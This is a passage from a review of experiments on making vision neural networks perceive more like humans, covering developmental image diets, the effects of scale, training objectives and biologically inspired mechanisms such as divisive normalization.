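where *P*<sub>max</sub> is the power of the strongest pattern in the image and *C*<sub>*t*</sub> is contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set how much the procedure deletes at birth and how quickly the threshold falls. Once sensitivity reaches 1, the threshold is zero and nothing disappears.

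The main test used pictures in which shape and texture conflict, like the cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among answers that name either the shape or the texture, and it is about 0.96 in adults. A ResNet-50 trained on EcoSet in the usual way scored 0.34. Three versions of the developmental diet raised this to 0.70, 0.83 and 0.90. The version that scored 0.70 also classified ordinary pictures slightly better than the standard network (65.0% correct against 63.0%), while the one that scored 0.83 was 4.3 percentage points less accurate than the standard network.

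Blur, the focus of earlier experiments, had a minor effect. Blur alone gave a shape bias of 0.41, and blur with reduced colour gave 0.44. Contrast alone gave 0.73, and all three together gave 0.85. Lu and colleagues explain that strong, coarse patterns mostly carry an object's overall form, while faint ones carry texture, and that blurring leaves the faint coarse patterns in place.

The order of the images also matters. In a control experiment, Lu and colleagues shuffled the stages, so that the network saw the same range of degraded images without any progression from poor to good. Its shape bias was clearly lower than with the chronological order, which suggests that data augmentation alone does not explain the diet's effect.

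Lu and colleagues also tested the networks on pictures with 16 kinds of damage. When the damage was severe, the network trained on the diet was about twice as accurate as the standard one on pictures with noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on those with faults in picture quality such as heavy compression. It was also more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. Under the strongest version of one such attack, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the standard network.

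Another test uses scenes with simple shapes hidden in them, such as a landscape whose parts form the outline of an object. The standard network identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of pictures, and the most shape-biased one did so in 36.2%. Training on pictures with altered textures is a well-known way to raise shape bias, but a network trained this way identified only 14.3%. A high score on conflicting cues therefore doesn't guarantee that a network can use shape in other settings.

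Human development explains these results only in part. The measurements fix the form of the developmental curves, but not β, λ or the number of months in each pass. Lu and colleagues tried a range of values and picked the three versions for their balance of shape bias and accuracy. The score of 0.90 is thus the result of a search for high shape bias, and nobody could have predicted it from data on infants alone. However, they chose these settings on a small dataset, and the same settings then worked on EcoSet and ImageNet. The balanced version also raised shape bias in all nine architectures they tried, which included both convolutional networks and transformers.

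*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports that networks became more robust after a similar programme, in which the images change from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, and also appear in the smooth sequences that an infant would see. Some of the networks' behaviour resembled that of infants on the visual cliff, a glass-covered drop that babies learn to avoid.

These experiments fit the view that human-like perception emerges from training, since the architecture and the objective stay the same. But they also make the distinction between images and architecture less clear. An infant's poor vision comes from its eyes and brain, but the experiments imitate it by altering the training images. A biological constraint can therefore shape what a network learns without being part of the finished network.

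### The dispute over scale

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that more training and larger networks once made networks more human-like but no longer do. For several years, networks that classified objects better also matched the primate brain better, so neuroscientists could expect to benefit from engineers' next networks. Linsley and colleagues think that the best networks now succeed in ways that primates do not.

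Networks matched one set of IT recordings better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, and worse beyond that. At about 70%, the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Linsley and colleagues also tested hundreds of ready-made networks from a public library against a second set of recordings. These came from monkeys that looked at different places in natural scenes, so researchers could map how strongly neurons responded to each part. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people at classification, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

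The remaining comparison is between the parts of an image that people and networks use to recognize an object. People playing an online game marked the regions they found most useful. For the networks, Linsley and colleagues calculated how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the decision. The human and network maps agreed best for a ResNet of moderate accuracy. Agreement dropped sharply in more accurate networks, which relied more on backgrounds, watermarks and other clues that people ignore. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the same trade-off between accuracy and agreement with people.

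These results seem to conflict with several others. The table lists the main ones and shows whether the researchers fitted anything to the human or brain data, or to the task, before scoring the network.

| Study | Compared with | Fitted? | What happens in larger or more accurate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raugel and colleagues | fMRI and MEG | Yes | Agreement rises slightly with size |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Monkey neurons | Yes | Rises, then levels off |
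| Gokce and Schrimpf | Confusions between objects | Yes | Keeps rising |
| Demircan and colleagues | Learning a hidden rule | Yes | Rises with size |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues | Odd-one-out choices | Both ways | No effect of size |
| Linsley and colleagues | Monkey IT | Yes | Rises, then falls with accuracy |
| Linsley and colleagues | Regions used for recognition | No | Rises, then falls with accuracy |
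| Kumar and colleagues | Visible distortions | No | Rises, then falls with accuracy |
| Hernández-Cámara and colleagues | Visible distortions | No | Falls with size |

The effect of scale depends partly on the level of perception. Scale does the most harm on judgements of distortion and tends to help on tasks that depend on knowledge of objects. The same order appears within single studies, where differences in method between studies can't explain it. Raugel and colleagues found that size helped mainly in higher brain areas, and Gokce and Schrimpf found that more computation helped least for V1, more for V2, V4 and IT, and most for behaviour.

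Even so, "low" and "high" are too coarse to predict every result. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) tested how well networks match people's sense that something in a picture looks unnatural. Among networks that encode images, larger ones agreed somewhat better with people about faces with upside-down eyes and mouths (the correlation between size and agreement was 0.38), but not about faulty lighting (−0.11). Among networks that generate images, larger ones generally agreed better with people. Odd-one-out choices also depend on knowledge of objects, but a network's size made no difference to how well it matched people's choices.

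Fitting could also explain the gains from larger networks, because it can exploit their extra features, and all the lasting gains in the table come from fitted measures. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which the advantage of larger language models at predicting brain activity shrank or reversed once the researchers allowed for the number of features. The larger DINOv3 networks have wider layers, and the encoding score doesn't correct for this beyond the usual penalty on large weights. Some of the gain of 0.011 may therefore come from having more features. The number of features can't explain the effect of training, because it is the same before and after.

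But fitting doesn't account for the whole conflict, because it seems to exaggerate the benefits of scale without creating them. Gokce and colleagues compressed each network's features to 30,000 random combinations before fitting, so that every network had the same number, and agreement still rose with scale before levelling off. When they used RSA without any fitting, the trend was weaker but went in the same direction. In the odd-one-out task, size didn't matter even with a fitted transformation.

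Brain scores may also be too insensitive to tell good networks apart. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared a wide range of vision networks with human visual cortex, using both RSA and a fitted linear map, and found that many scored almost the same. If the measure can't separate networks that differ, scores will level off even if the networks are still improving as models of the brain.

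The remaining results are for IT, where both sides studied the same level of perception with much the same method. They also share a dataset, since the first recordings that Linsley and colleagues discuss are among the eight in the 2026 study. There, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with IT was 0.83, and Gokce and colleagues report that agreement keeps rising even among their more accurate networks.

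The two groups' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the groups mean different things by an accurate network. Gokce and colleagues used a threshold of 40% accuracy. Above it, the correlation between accuracy and agreement, averaged over all eight datasets, was 0.67 for networks trained on ImageNet. But Linsley and colleagues also find improvement between 40% and 70%. They place the start of the decline at about 70%, and the controlled experiments include few networks far beyond that point. The twelve larger ready-made networks are more accurate, and they stay on the plateau.

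The evidence for an actual decline in IT is also less secure than the evidence for a plateau. Linsley and colleagues draw their trend through the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy. If that trend turns down at the network that matches IT best, every more accurate network must match it less well, so only the steepness of the drop is informative. Linsley and colleagues also looked for features of the more accurate networks that would explain their agreement with IT, but neither size, training data, type of architecture nor any other feature they examined did. This would be expected if agreement had stopped depending on these factors. And because they used ready-made networks, any decline could come from newer training recipes instead of from accuracy or size.

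The maps of useful regions are better evidence for their argument. Agreement on these maps fell steeply, and they measure how a network recognises objects, not just whether its activity contains the right information. This fall is compatible with the steady rise in behavioural agreement that Gokce and Schrimpf found. A network that often fails to recognise objects can't confuse them in a human way, so learning to recognise them brings its errors closer to ours. But it can still rely on different parts of the image than people do, for example by identifying a fish from the hands of the angler holding it.

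Linsley and colleagues expect more from training large networks on moving, lifelike scenes, with objectives closer to those of a developing animal, than from making the architecture more brain-like. They allow that some features of the brain, such as its noise and its map-like layout, may have to be built in. The developmental diet gives some support to their emphasis on training, because it changed what a ResNet-50 relies on without changing the network's size or design. Lu and colleagues did not compare their networks with brain recordings, so it is not known whether such a diet would also raise the plateau in IT.

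## Experiments that change the objective

The experiments on image diets and network size mostly left the training objective unchanged. The idea that the objective could explain how vision works is much older than deep networks. Fred Attneave in 1954 and Horace Barlow in 1961 argued that the visual system encodes natural images economically, an idea now called the efficient coding hypothesis. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar brightness and colour, so recording each point separately would be mostly redundant. *Efficient Visual Coding* (2013) explains that Attneave suggested measuring this redundancy by how well one can predict a missing piece of an image from the rest.

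A theory of this kind needs a benefit to maximise and a cost to keep down. In the general form that *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) describes, the best settings θ* of a visual system are

θ* = arg max<sub>θ</sub> E[ *B*(*x*; θ) − *C*(*x*; θ) ]

Here *B* is the benefit, typically the information that the responses carry about image *x*; *C* is a cost such as neural activity; and E averages over natural images. The best code removes most of the redundancy when there is little noise but keeps more of it when there is a lot, just as people repeat themselves on a bad telephone line.

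The classic evidence for the theory comes from small patches of natural photographs. Algorithms that learn to encode these patches efficiently develop filters for edges and bars, much like the neurons of V1. This similarity to neurons does not show whether an efficient code also matches people's judgments of images.

### Learning to reconstruct

*From Images to Perception* tests this with PerceptNet, whose layers imitate the stages from the retina to V1 and include divisive normalization, which divides each unit's response by the activity of its neighbours. The researchers kept this architecture fixed and changed only the objective. They attached a mirror-image network, the decoder, which turns the V1-like code back into a picture, and trained both halves together on about 200,000 ImageNet photographs. If *E* is the encoder, *D* the decoder, *x* the clean picture and *x̃* the picture that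 goes in, training reduces

mean (*x* − *D*(*E*(*x̃*)))² + λ · mean |*E*(*x̃*)|

For plain reconstruction, the input *x̃* is the clean picture and λ is zero. For denoising and deblurring, *x̃* is a noisy or blurred copy. For sparse coding, *x̃* is clean but λ is above zero, which penalises activity and so pushes the network to represent each picture with few active units.

After plain reconstruction training, distances between representations agreed best with the human ratings in TID2013 at the end of the encoder, the stage that represents V1. Training to denoise improved the agreement up to a noise standard deviation of about 0.1 and reduced it beyond that. Training to deblur improved it when the blur was slight but reduced it when the blur was heavy. Sparsity had a weaker effect, and a moderate amount worked best.

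The researchers suggest that human vision may be tuned to remove just these amounts of noise and blur, but there is a simpler explanation. TID2013 contains noisy and blurred pictures, and a network trained to remove heavy noise will represent a very noisy copy much like the original, although people easily see the difference. Its agreement with people would therefore fall whatever human vision is tuned to. A better test would compare these amounts with an independent estimate of how much noise and blur the eye has to deal with. The paper also gives no scores for an untrained PerceptNet, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from reconstruction and how much from the brain-like design.

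### Efficient coding in deeper layers

Efficient coding is mainly a theory of the first stages of vision. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) extended it to an 11-layer network. Each layer combines the outputs of fixed wavelet filters according to the principal components of its input, without labels or a task.

They then tested whether people could recognise what the last layer's features responded to. For each feature, they collected the photographs that activated it most and least. Participants saw 24 pictures from one extreme and chose which of two other groups they resembled, so guessing would give 50%. With features learned from only 10,000 photographs, participants were right 87% of the time. The figure was 68% for an untrained network of the same design and 96% for one trained on a million labelled photographs. When only the last layer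 had learned anything, it was 60%, so the method works only if the earlier layers learn too. (The test shows that people can see what a feature picks out. It doesn't show that they use the same feature when they judge similarity.)

The method also improved predictions of brain responses in higher visual areas. A network trained this way on 1,000 photographs did much better than an untrained one, and training it on labels afterwards improved its later layers further. With 1,000 images, this combination clearly beat ordinary supervised training, but with 10,000 the two were about equal. Passi and colleagues conclude that efficient coding gives a network a good start, but that strong classification and the best brain predictions still require supervision.

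### Eight classes instead of a thousand

Mehta and Bonner asked how detailed that supervision has to be. ImageNet's 1,000 labels distinguish many breeds of dog, whereas infants seem to begin with much broader distinctions, such as animate and inanimate. To vary the level of detail, Mehta and Bonner took the representations of about 1.26 million ImageNet photographs from an existing network and computed their principal components. Dividing the photographs at the median of the first component gives two classes. Dividing them at the median of the second as well gives four, and *n* components give

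*K* = 2<sup>*n*</sup> classes

With three components, for instance, a picture gets the code 101, one of eight possible labels, if it is above the median on the first and third components and below it on the second. When the representations come from CLIP, the first component separates natural objects from manufactured ones. The second is odder, with big cats at one end and fruit on branches at the other.

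They trained hundreds of networks from random weights on between 2 and 64 such classes. Within each architecture, the photographs and training settings stayed the same and only the labels changed. They then compared the networks with monkey IT, human higher visual areas and the THINGS similarity judgements. They used RSA so that no fitting could make up for differences between networks.

A network trained on eight classes matched or exceeded the brain agreement of one trained on all 1,000. On human similarity judgements, it did better than the 1,000-class network and every ready-made network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. The advantage over 1,000 classes also appeared in a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Networks trained on coarse labels for 10,000 photographs agreed with people more than the 1,000-class network trained on about a million.

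Whether coarse labels help depends on how the classes are defined. As a control, Mehta and Bonner made classes in the same way from the principal components of raw pixels, which mostly reflect brightness, contrast and rough layout. Networks trained on these classes matched higher visual areas less well than untrained networks did. Training on the wrong distinctions can therefore make a network less like the brain.

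Surprisingly, a network trained on eight labels from CLIP resembles people more than CLIP does. One likely reason is that a network can contain a distinction but give it too little weight, as in the fruit example. Mehta and Bonner found something similar in AlexNet, where four coarse classes overlapped, while a new network trained on those classes separated them well. When they used an encoding model, which can reweight features, eight-class networks only approached the 1,000-class level in higher visual areas, and matching it took 32 classes. Coarse training therefore seems to work largely by changing which distinctions dominate. It does more than discard detail, because reducing the 1,000-class network to its leading components did not produce the same agreement.

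The advantage may also be limited to broad distinctions. The eight-class network did better on 82% of the 1,854 THINGS concepts, but each concept's score covers its similarity to all the others. A network that separated animals from tools more cleanly would improve on nearly every concept without getting better at representing which animals look alike. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that people also recognise things in fine detail, which a handful of classes cannot teach.

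### Where the eight classes come from

One objection is that the labels are not simple. Three yes-or-no answers per picture carry at most three bits, but the questions come from CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images. Human language might therefore have influenced the new networks indirectly. Mehta and Bonner accept that the number of bits limits only the label, not the knowledge used to draw the boundaries between labels.

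Mehta and Bonner also tested labels that did not come from CLIP, which learned from captions. Networks trained on labels from AlexNet or DINOv3, neither of which learned from captions, matched the 1,000-class network on brain data and beat it on similarity judgements, except that two or four classes from DINOv3 gave no clear gain on the judgements. Mehta and Bonner then sorted the ImageNet categories by hand, starting from a language model's draft, into eight classes according to whether things are natural or artificial, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. Training on these classes matched 1,000-class training on brain data and beat it on similarity judgements, though it did slightly worse than training on the eight classes from CLIP. Training on classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, beat 1,000-class training on the judgements once there were ten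 classes, but on brain data only at 57.

These replies rule out the idea that the result depends on captions, but they are weaker evidence that a simple objective is enough by itself. AlexNet learned from human labels, WordNet records how people classify things, and neuroscientists already knew that the three handmade distinctions were important in visual cortex. DINOv3 is the best counterexample, since it learned without labels, but it learned from 1.7 billion images. The only labels that came from neither people nor a trained network were those from raw pixels, and they failed. An infant's brain would need some other source for its broad classes. Mehta and Bonner suggest that feedback from other brain areas, such as the thalamus or the amygdala, might supply them.

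### Between recognising and generating

Classification is a discriminative objective, which trains a network to tell classes apart and lets it ignore anything in the picture that doesn't help. A generative objective trains it to learn what pictures are like in general. Researchers have long argued over which objective better explains human vision, but the networks they compared usually differed in architecture and data too. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training the same network on different mixtures of the two objectives.

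The method relies on the fact that one set of outputs can serve both purposes. Let *f*(*x*)[*y*] be the network's score for label *y* on picture *x*. An ordinary classifier turns these scores into probabilities by comparing them with one another. A joint energy-based model also uses their total to measure how plausible the picture is:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp *f*(*x*)[*y*] / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp *f*(*x*)[*k*]

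*p*(*x*) ∝ Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp *f*(*x*)[*k*]

Training then maximises

α *c* log *p*(*x*) + (1 − α) log *p*(*y* | *x*)

averaged over the training pictures, where *c* keeps the two terms at a similar strength. At α = 0 the network is a pure classifier, and at α = 1 it never learns any labels. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 mixtures and compared them with people on six tests.

| Test | Best α |
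|---|---|
| Regions used to recognise an object | 0.3 |
| Judgements of gloss | 0.5 |
| Visible distortions | 0.6 |
| Errors on altered photographs | 0.5–0.6 |
| Shape against texture | 0.5–0.6 |
| Disagreement among people over a label | 0.8 |

The best agreement was always at an intermediate value of α. This is partly expected, because several of the tests require the network to name objects. A purely generative network has learned no names, so it was bound to do badly on them, and Chang Ortega and colleagues leave it out of one analysis of shape bias for this reason. They also describe shape bias as rising steadily with α, which does not fit well with a peak in the middle.

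The results on distortions and gloss are more informative. On the distortions that Zhang and colleagues collected, the mixture at 0.6 had the highest score in the two-choice task and nearly equalled the best classifier on just-noticeable differences. In 2021, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming found that a generative network predicted human judgements of gloss better than a supervised ResNet, a result that seemed to favour generative learning. In the new experiment, the pure classifier did better than the purely generative network, and an equal mixture beat both 2021 networks. Chang Ortega and colleagues infer that the earlier advantage came from differences in architecture. It could also have come from the generative training method, which was different in 2021.

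The study also didn't fully control for other factors. Training on full ImageNet pictures would have taken too much computation, so in the tests based on ImageNet the networks received pictures compressed by an existing autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct images. Even the "pure" classifier therefore relied on a generative network to process its input. The autoencoder alone agreed with people less than the mixtures did, so it can't explain their whole advantage.

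Existing image generators offer some further support for generative learning. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* measured how much flipping the eyes and mouth in a face, or mirroring the shadows in a scene, raised the prediction error of 25 generators. The increase tracked how unnatural people found the change, with a median correlation of 0.75 for faces and 0.33 for lighting. But prediction error did not track human ratings of ordinary distortions such as noise and blur. The generators also differ in size, architecture and training images, so the study can't isolate the effect of the objective.

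### Which parts belong to one object

A network trained to label whole photographs has little need to learn where one object ends and the next begins. People constantly make this distinction, and in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) measured how easily they do it. They showed 72 students photographs with two flickering dots, one always in the centre, and asked whether both dots were on the same object. Students answered faster when both dots were on the same object, especially if the dots were close together. They answered more slowly when a boundary within the object ran between the dots, or when several objects of the same kind were present.

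To test the networks, Adeli and colleagues trained a small read-out on about 30,000 other examples to give the same answer from the representations of the two patches under the dots. Several of the networks learned through DINO, a self-supervised method in which a network receives differently cropped and altered versions of a picture and learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. Another, the masked autoencoder (MAE), learned to fill in pictures with most of their patches hidden. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

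| Architecture and training | Smaller image set | Larger image set |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, labels | 70.6 | 72.2 |
| Transformer, DINO | 76.5 | 89.0 (DINOv2), 91.9 (DINOv3) |
| Transformer, MAE | 80.7 | – |
| ConvNeXt, labels | 60.0 | 67.4 |
| ConvNeXt, trained to imitate DINOv3 | – | 86.7 |

All the transformers have the same architecture, so their differences must come from training. The original DINO leads the supervised transformer by about six points on the smaller image set. DINOv3 leads by about twenty, but it also had far more images and a newer training recipe, so the objective may not account for the whole lead. More images alone don't produce such a gain, since they added less than two points to the supervised transformer. In a second test, Adeli and colleagues trained the read-out to predict how long the students took to answer, and the networks ranked in much the same order.

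Adeli and colleagues traced the difference to the similarities between patches. DINO networks represent a patch on a cat's ear more like a patch on its tail than like a patch on the sofa behind it. The more clearly a network separated objects in this way, the better it predicted human response times (a correlation of 0.95 across nine networks). The researchers then continued training four supervised networks on ImageNet labels while also making them copy DINOv3's table of similarities between patches. Grouping accuracy rose by 8 to 18 points, and agreement with human response times improved in all four. This is better evidence than comparing different networks, because the architecture stayed fixed while the suspected cause changed.

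In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025), networks trained by masked reconstruction became sensitive to the overall arrangement of a picture and showed some of the grouping effects known from Gestalt psychology, such as completing an interrupted contour. Further training on classification removed much of this sensitivity. Convolutional networks trained by masked reconstruction were also sensitive to overall arrangement, so the sensitivity doesn't require a transformer.

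### Several views of one scene

All these objectives treat each photograph as unrelated to the others. People see the same scene from many positions as they move, and this may be how they learn about 3D shape. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested networks trained in a similar way. The main one, VGGT, is a transformer that receives several pictures of a scene and learns to predict where the camera was for each and how far away every point is. It has no built-in rules of geometry and no components designed specifically for objects.

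The test is an odd-one-out task with a correct answer. Two pictures show the same object from different angles, and the third shows another object. Some objects are familiar, such as chairs and cars, and others are abstract shapes that nobody has seen before. More than 300 people did about 25,000 trials. VGGT had no training on the task, so Bonnen and colleagues used a by-product of its normal training. VGGT estimates how reliable each of its distance estimates is, and this estimated reliability is higher when two pictures show the same object. They gave VGGT the pictures two at a time and took as its answer the picture whose pairs had the lowest estimated reliability.

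VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9% on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The difference was not statistically significant. DINOv2, which supplies the first stage of VGGT, scored 28.5%. These scores would correspond to about 89%, 86% and 52% correct answers in a choice among three pictures. VGGT and people also had difficulty with similar trials. People were right on 63% of the trials where VGGT's reliability estimates separated the objects least clearly and on 92.5% of those where they separated them most clearly. People took up to a second longer on trials that VGGT could solve only in its later layers.

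Bonnen and colleagues regard this as support for the empiricist view that perception can arise from general learning, without inborn knowledge about objects. The result does show that a network can reach human accuracy here without such knowledge built in, but not that the objective alone made the difference. The architecture changed along with the training, because VGGT adds many layers to DINOv2 and can compare pictures within the network, while DINOv2 has to process each one separately. None of the three other multi-view networks that Bonnen and colleagues tested reached the human level. VGGT also learned from exact distances and camera positions, which are more than eyes and a sense of balance provide. Bonnen and colleagues themselves point out that the close match in timing may only mean that hard trials are hard for any system.

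### Why studies disagree about labels

VGGT's training isn't strictly self-supervised, because its targets are not computed from the pictures alone, but it used no object labels either. Most of the dispute over supervision is about the simpler choice between labels and no labels, and the answer seems to depend on the task. For visible distortions, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues recommend networks trained on labels, and *A study of deep perceptual metrics for image quality assessment* (2022) also concludes that supervised training is still best. Self-supervised networks do better on object grouping and, mostly, on colour thresholds.

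Some of this could reflect what each objective allows a network to ignore. A classifier can give the right label without knowing the outline of an apple or its exact shade of red. Ehab and colleagues found that the similarity of nearby colours changed more gradually in CLIP-type networks than in DINOv2, as if training on meaning had smoothed over small differences. But this explains only part of the pattern, because a classifier can also ignore slight blur and noise, and classifiers match people well on those.

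The networks on the two sides of the dispute also belong to different generations. The distortion results of Hernández-Cámara and colleagues come from AlexNets that solved puzzles, coloured pictures or predicted rotations and clusters. Networks trained with these early methods learned much less about objects, reaching 30–40% accuracy on ImageNet compared with 56.5% for the supervised AlexNet. The grouping results come from modern transformers trained with DINO and masked reconstruction. "Self-supervised" is therefore too broad a category to have one effect. Muttenthaler and colleagues had already found that contrastive networks agreed with people about object similarity much more than puzzle-solving networks did. Researchers also define the category differently. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* counts CLIP as self-supervised, while Ehab and colleagues group networks trained with language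 separately.

The studies also differ in how they score networks. Adeli and colleagues trained a read-out on the networks' representations, while the distortion and colour studies used plain distances, which depend on how much weight a network gives each feature. Zhang and colleagues, who added up distances from several layers, found little advantage for training with labels, even on distortions.

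Supervised training also varies, but nearly all these comparisons use ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Mehta and Bonner's results suggest that, for object similarity, the problem may be such fine labels rather than labelling itself. They didn't test whether eight broad classes would also help with colour or grouping. Even within one family of networks, Chang Ortega and colleagues found that the best balance between labels and image structure ranged from 0.3 to 0.8 depending on the test, so there may be no single objective that makes a network most human-like at everything.

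## Experiments that build biological mechanisms into the network

Researchers can give a network a mechanism that biologists have found in the visual system, rather than change its training data. If human-like perception depends on architecture, the network's responses should then match people's more closely than those of an otherwise identical network without the mechanism.

### The case for design

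Standard networks lack many features of the visual system. In the brain, neurons inhibit their neighbours, later areas send signals back to earlier ones, and the centre of gaze takes up far more of the cortex than the edges of the visual field. People cope easily with fog, darkness and noise, which can make a network perform badly. Hernández Cámara suggests that the missing mechanisms could be one reason for this difference.

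AlexNet included a form of inhibition between neighbouring units, which its designers considered one of the two most important parts of the architecture. VGG's designers found that it wasn't worthwhile in their own network, and it then largely disappeared from the field. Because VGG's designers wanted accurate classification, their choice is no evidence about whether such inhibition makes a network's perception more or less human-like.

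In a talk at MIT, *Aligning deep networks with human vision will require novel neural architectures*, the vision scientist Thomas Serre (2025) called for new architectures as well as new training images and methods. He finds it hard to relate a transformer's operations to neural circuits. He considers networks with cortex-like feedback a compelling alternative, especially for visual reasoning that goes beyond naming objects. Linsley and colleagues, including Serre, also want algorithms grounded in biological vision, having found that greater scale no longer makes networks more like primates.

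Most of the evidence in the talk, however, concerns training. Serre's group trained both convolutional networks and transformers to rely on the parts of an image that people find useful. He infers that misalignment has "probably little to do with the underlying neural architectures". In a preliminary experiment, the group also trained a small transformer to predict the next frame of a smooth video, and it came to rely on parts of the image more similar to those people use. Training it to fill in randomly hidden patches did not have this effect.

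These results show that an ordinary architecture can learn a human-like strategy when researchers supply the right data or objective. A different architecture might still make that strategy easier to learn, so that it emerges from ordinary training.

A biological mechanism can benefit a network in three ways that are easily confused. It can make the network more robust, so that it still works on damaged or unfamiliar images, make its activity more like that of recorded neurons, or bring its responses closer to human judgements. People are robust too, but a network can become robust without becoming more human-like if it becomes insensitive to damage that people plainly see. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, for example, training on noisy images reduced agreement with people.

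### Divisive normalization in fog and darkness

Divisive normalization, the division by neighbours' activity that PerceptNet also uses, is the best-studied of these mechanisms. In the form that Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2024), in *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, used, the response of unit *k* is

*y*<sub>*k*</sub> = *z*<sub>*k*</sub> / (β + Σ<sub>*s*</sub> γ<sub>*ks*</sub> |*z*<sub>*s*</sub>|)

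Here *z*<sub>*k*</sub> is the unit's response before normalization. The sum runs over the unit and its neighbours, and γ<sub>*ks*</sub> sets how strongly unit *s* inhibits unit *k*. If the constant β is large compared with the sum, the division has little effect on the relative sizes of the responses. The network learns β and γ along with its other weights.

Suppose a unit responds to an edge with 8 and its two neighbours respond with 6 and 4. If β and every γ are 1, the normalized response is 8 / (1 + 18), or 0.42. If fog cuts all three responses to a quarter, they become 2, 1.5 and 1, and the normalized response is 2 / (1 + 4.5), or 0.36. The unit's unnormalized response falls by 75%, but its normalized response falls by only 14%.

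The same formula can produce masking, in which a faint pattern is harder to see against a busy background. A unit that responds with 2 while its two neighbours do not respond has a normalized response of 2 / 3, or 0.67. If both neighbours respond with 8, this drops to 2 / 19, or 0.11.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested the mechanism on segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, for instance as road, car or pedestrian. They used a U-Net, a convolutional network that compresses an image into a small representation and then expands that representation back to full size. They added four normalization layers to the first half of one version, which increased the number of weights by only 1.8%. They trained each version ten times on clear daytime photographs of German streets. They also trained both versions on a larger set that included the same photographs with artificial fog added.

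The score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area the two cover. It is 1 for a perfect segmentation.

| Test images | Clear training, without normalization | Clear training, with | Clear and foggy training, without | Clear and foggy training, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Light fog | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Heavy fog | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
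| Night | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Driving simulator | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Normalization helped in every condition, but different training images helped much more. In heavy fog, the mechanism raised the score by 0.08 and foggy training images raised it by 0.37. Even at night, adding foggy daytime images helped more than adding the mechanism. (The foggy set made the training collection four times as large, though it contained no new scenes.)

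Normalization still helped with images unlike any in training. After training on clear and foggy streets, the network gained 0.09 from normalization on pictures from a driving simulator, compared with 0.01 in the fog it had trained on. Engineers can't collect training images for every condition a car will meet, so a mechanism that helps with unforeseen ones has some practical value.

Normalization seems to work by making the network's output more stable. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues compared a network's segmentation of a clear scene with its segmentation of the same scene in heavy fog. The overlap was 0.61 with normalization and 0.48 without. Normalization also restored the network's internal responses to edges that had almost vanished in the fog.

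However, a stable output is not necessarily human-like. Hernández Cámara tested the network with normalization on his ten low-level phenomena. It clearly reproduced only one, the levelling-off of the response as contrast increases, and partly reproduced four others. It was most sensitive to the finest light and dark stripes, whereas human sensitivity peaks at intermediate ones. It also showed almost no masking by stripes of similar orientation.

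The failure on masking is surprising, since vision scientists use divisive normalization to explain masking in people. The network probably failed because masking depends on which units inhibit which. It learned its values of γ for segmenting streets, and that task may not require inhibition between units that prefer similar orientations. The right kind of mechanism may therefore not be enough if training sets its weights for another purpose. The results do not include a matching network without normalization, so the battery was not a controlled test.

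### Mechanism against visual environment

A second experiment compared the effect of normalization with that of the training images. In *Alignment of color discrimination in humans and image segmentation networks*, Hernández-Cámara, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) trained six U-Nets, one with and one without normalization on each of three image collections: street scenes in daylight, underwater photographs with a strong blue cast, and pictures of pets with all colour removed.

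The human benchmark was the MacAdam ellipse around white. It is longest in the yellow-blue direction and shortest in the red-green direction, so a shift towards yellow or blue must be larger than one towards red or green before people notice it.

A segmentation network doesn't output a judgement of whether two colours differ, so the researchers measured how well it segmented images under coloured light. They estimated the surface reflectance at each pixel and recalculated the image under lights of many hues and saturations. A network's tolerance region contained all the lights under which its segmentation score stayed within a chosen percentage of the original.

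The training images had a much larger effect than normalization. Both networks trained on street scenes had tolerance regions elongated in the yellow-blue direction, like the human ellipse. The regions of the other four were much larger and rounder. The researchers measured the distance between each network's region and the human ellipse 300 times, using 20 randomly chosen test images each time. The distances for different training environments hardly overlapped. Normalization brought the region modestly closer to the human ellipse, and only after training on natural images.

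Natural light may explain this, because daylight varies between yellowish and bluish over the day. A network trained on outdoor images has to recognise similar objects under both, so it learns to tolerate that variation. In support of this, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues calculated the spread of colours in the street scenes directly from the images, without a network, and found that it was elongated in roughly the human direction.

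The size of each region depends on how much performance loss is tolerated, and the researchers acknowledge that their threshold is arbitrary. They used 3% to calculate the distances and also plotted regions for 5% and 10%. (Hernández Cámara's later account of the same comparison gives the threshold as 5%.) A higher threshold makes every region larger, and the distance from the human ellipse depends on size as well as shape. The direction and elongation of the regions are therefore better evidence than the distances.

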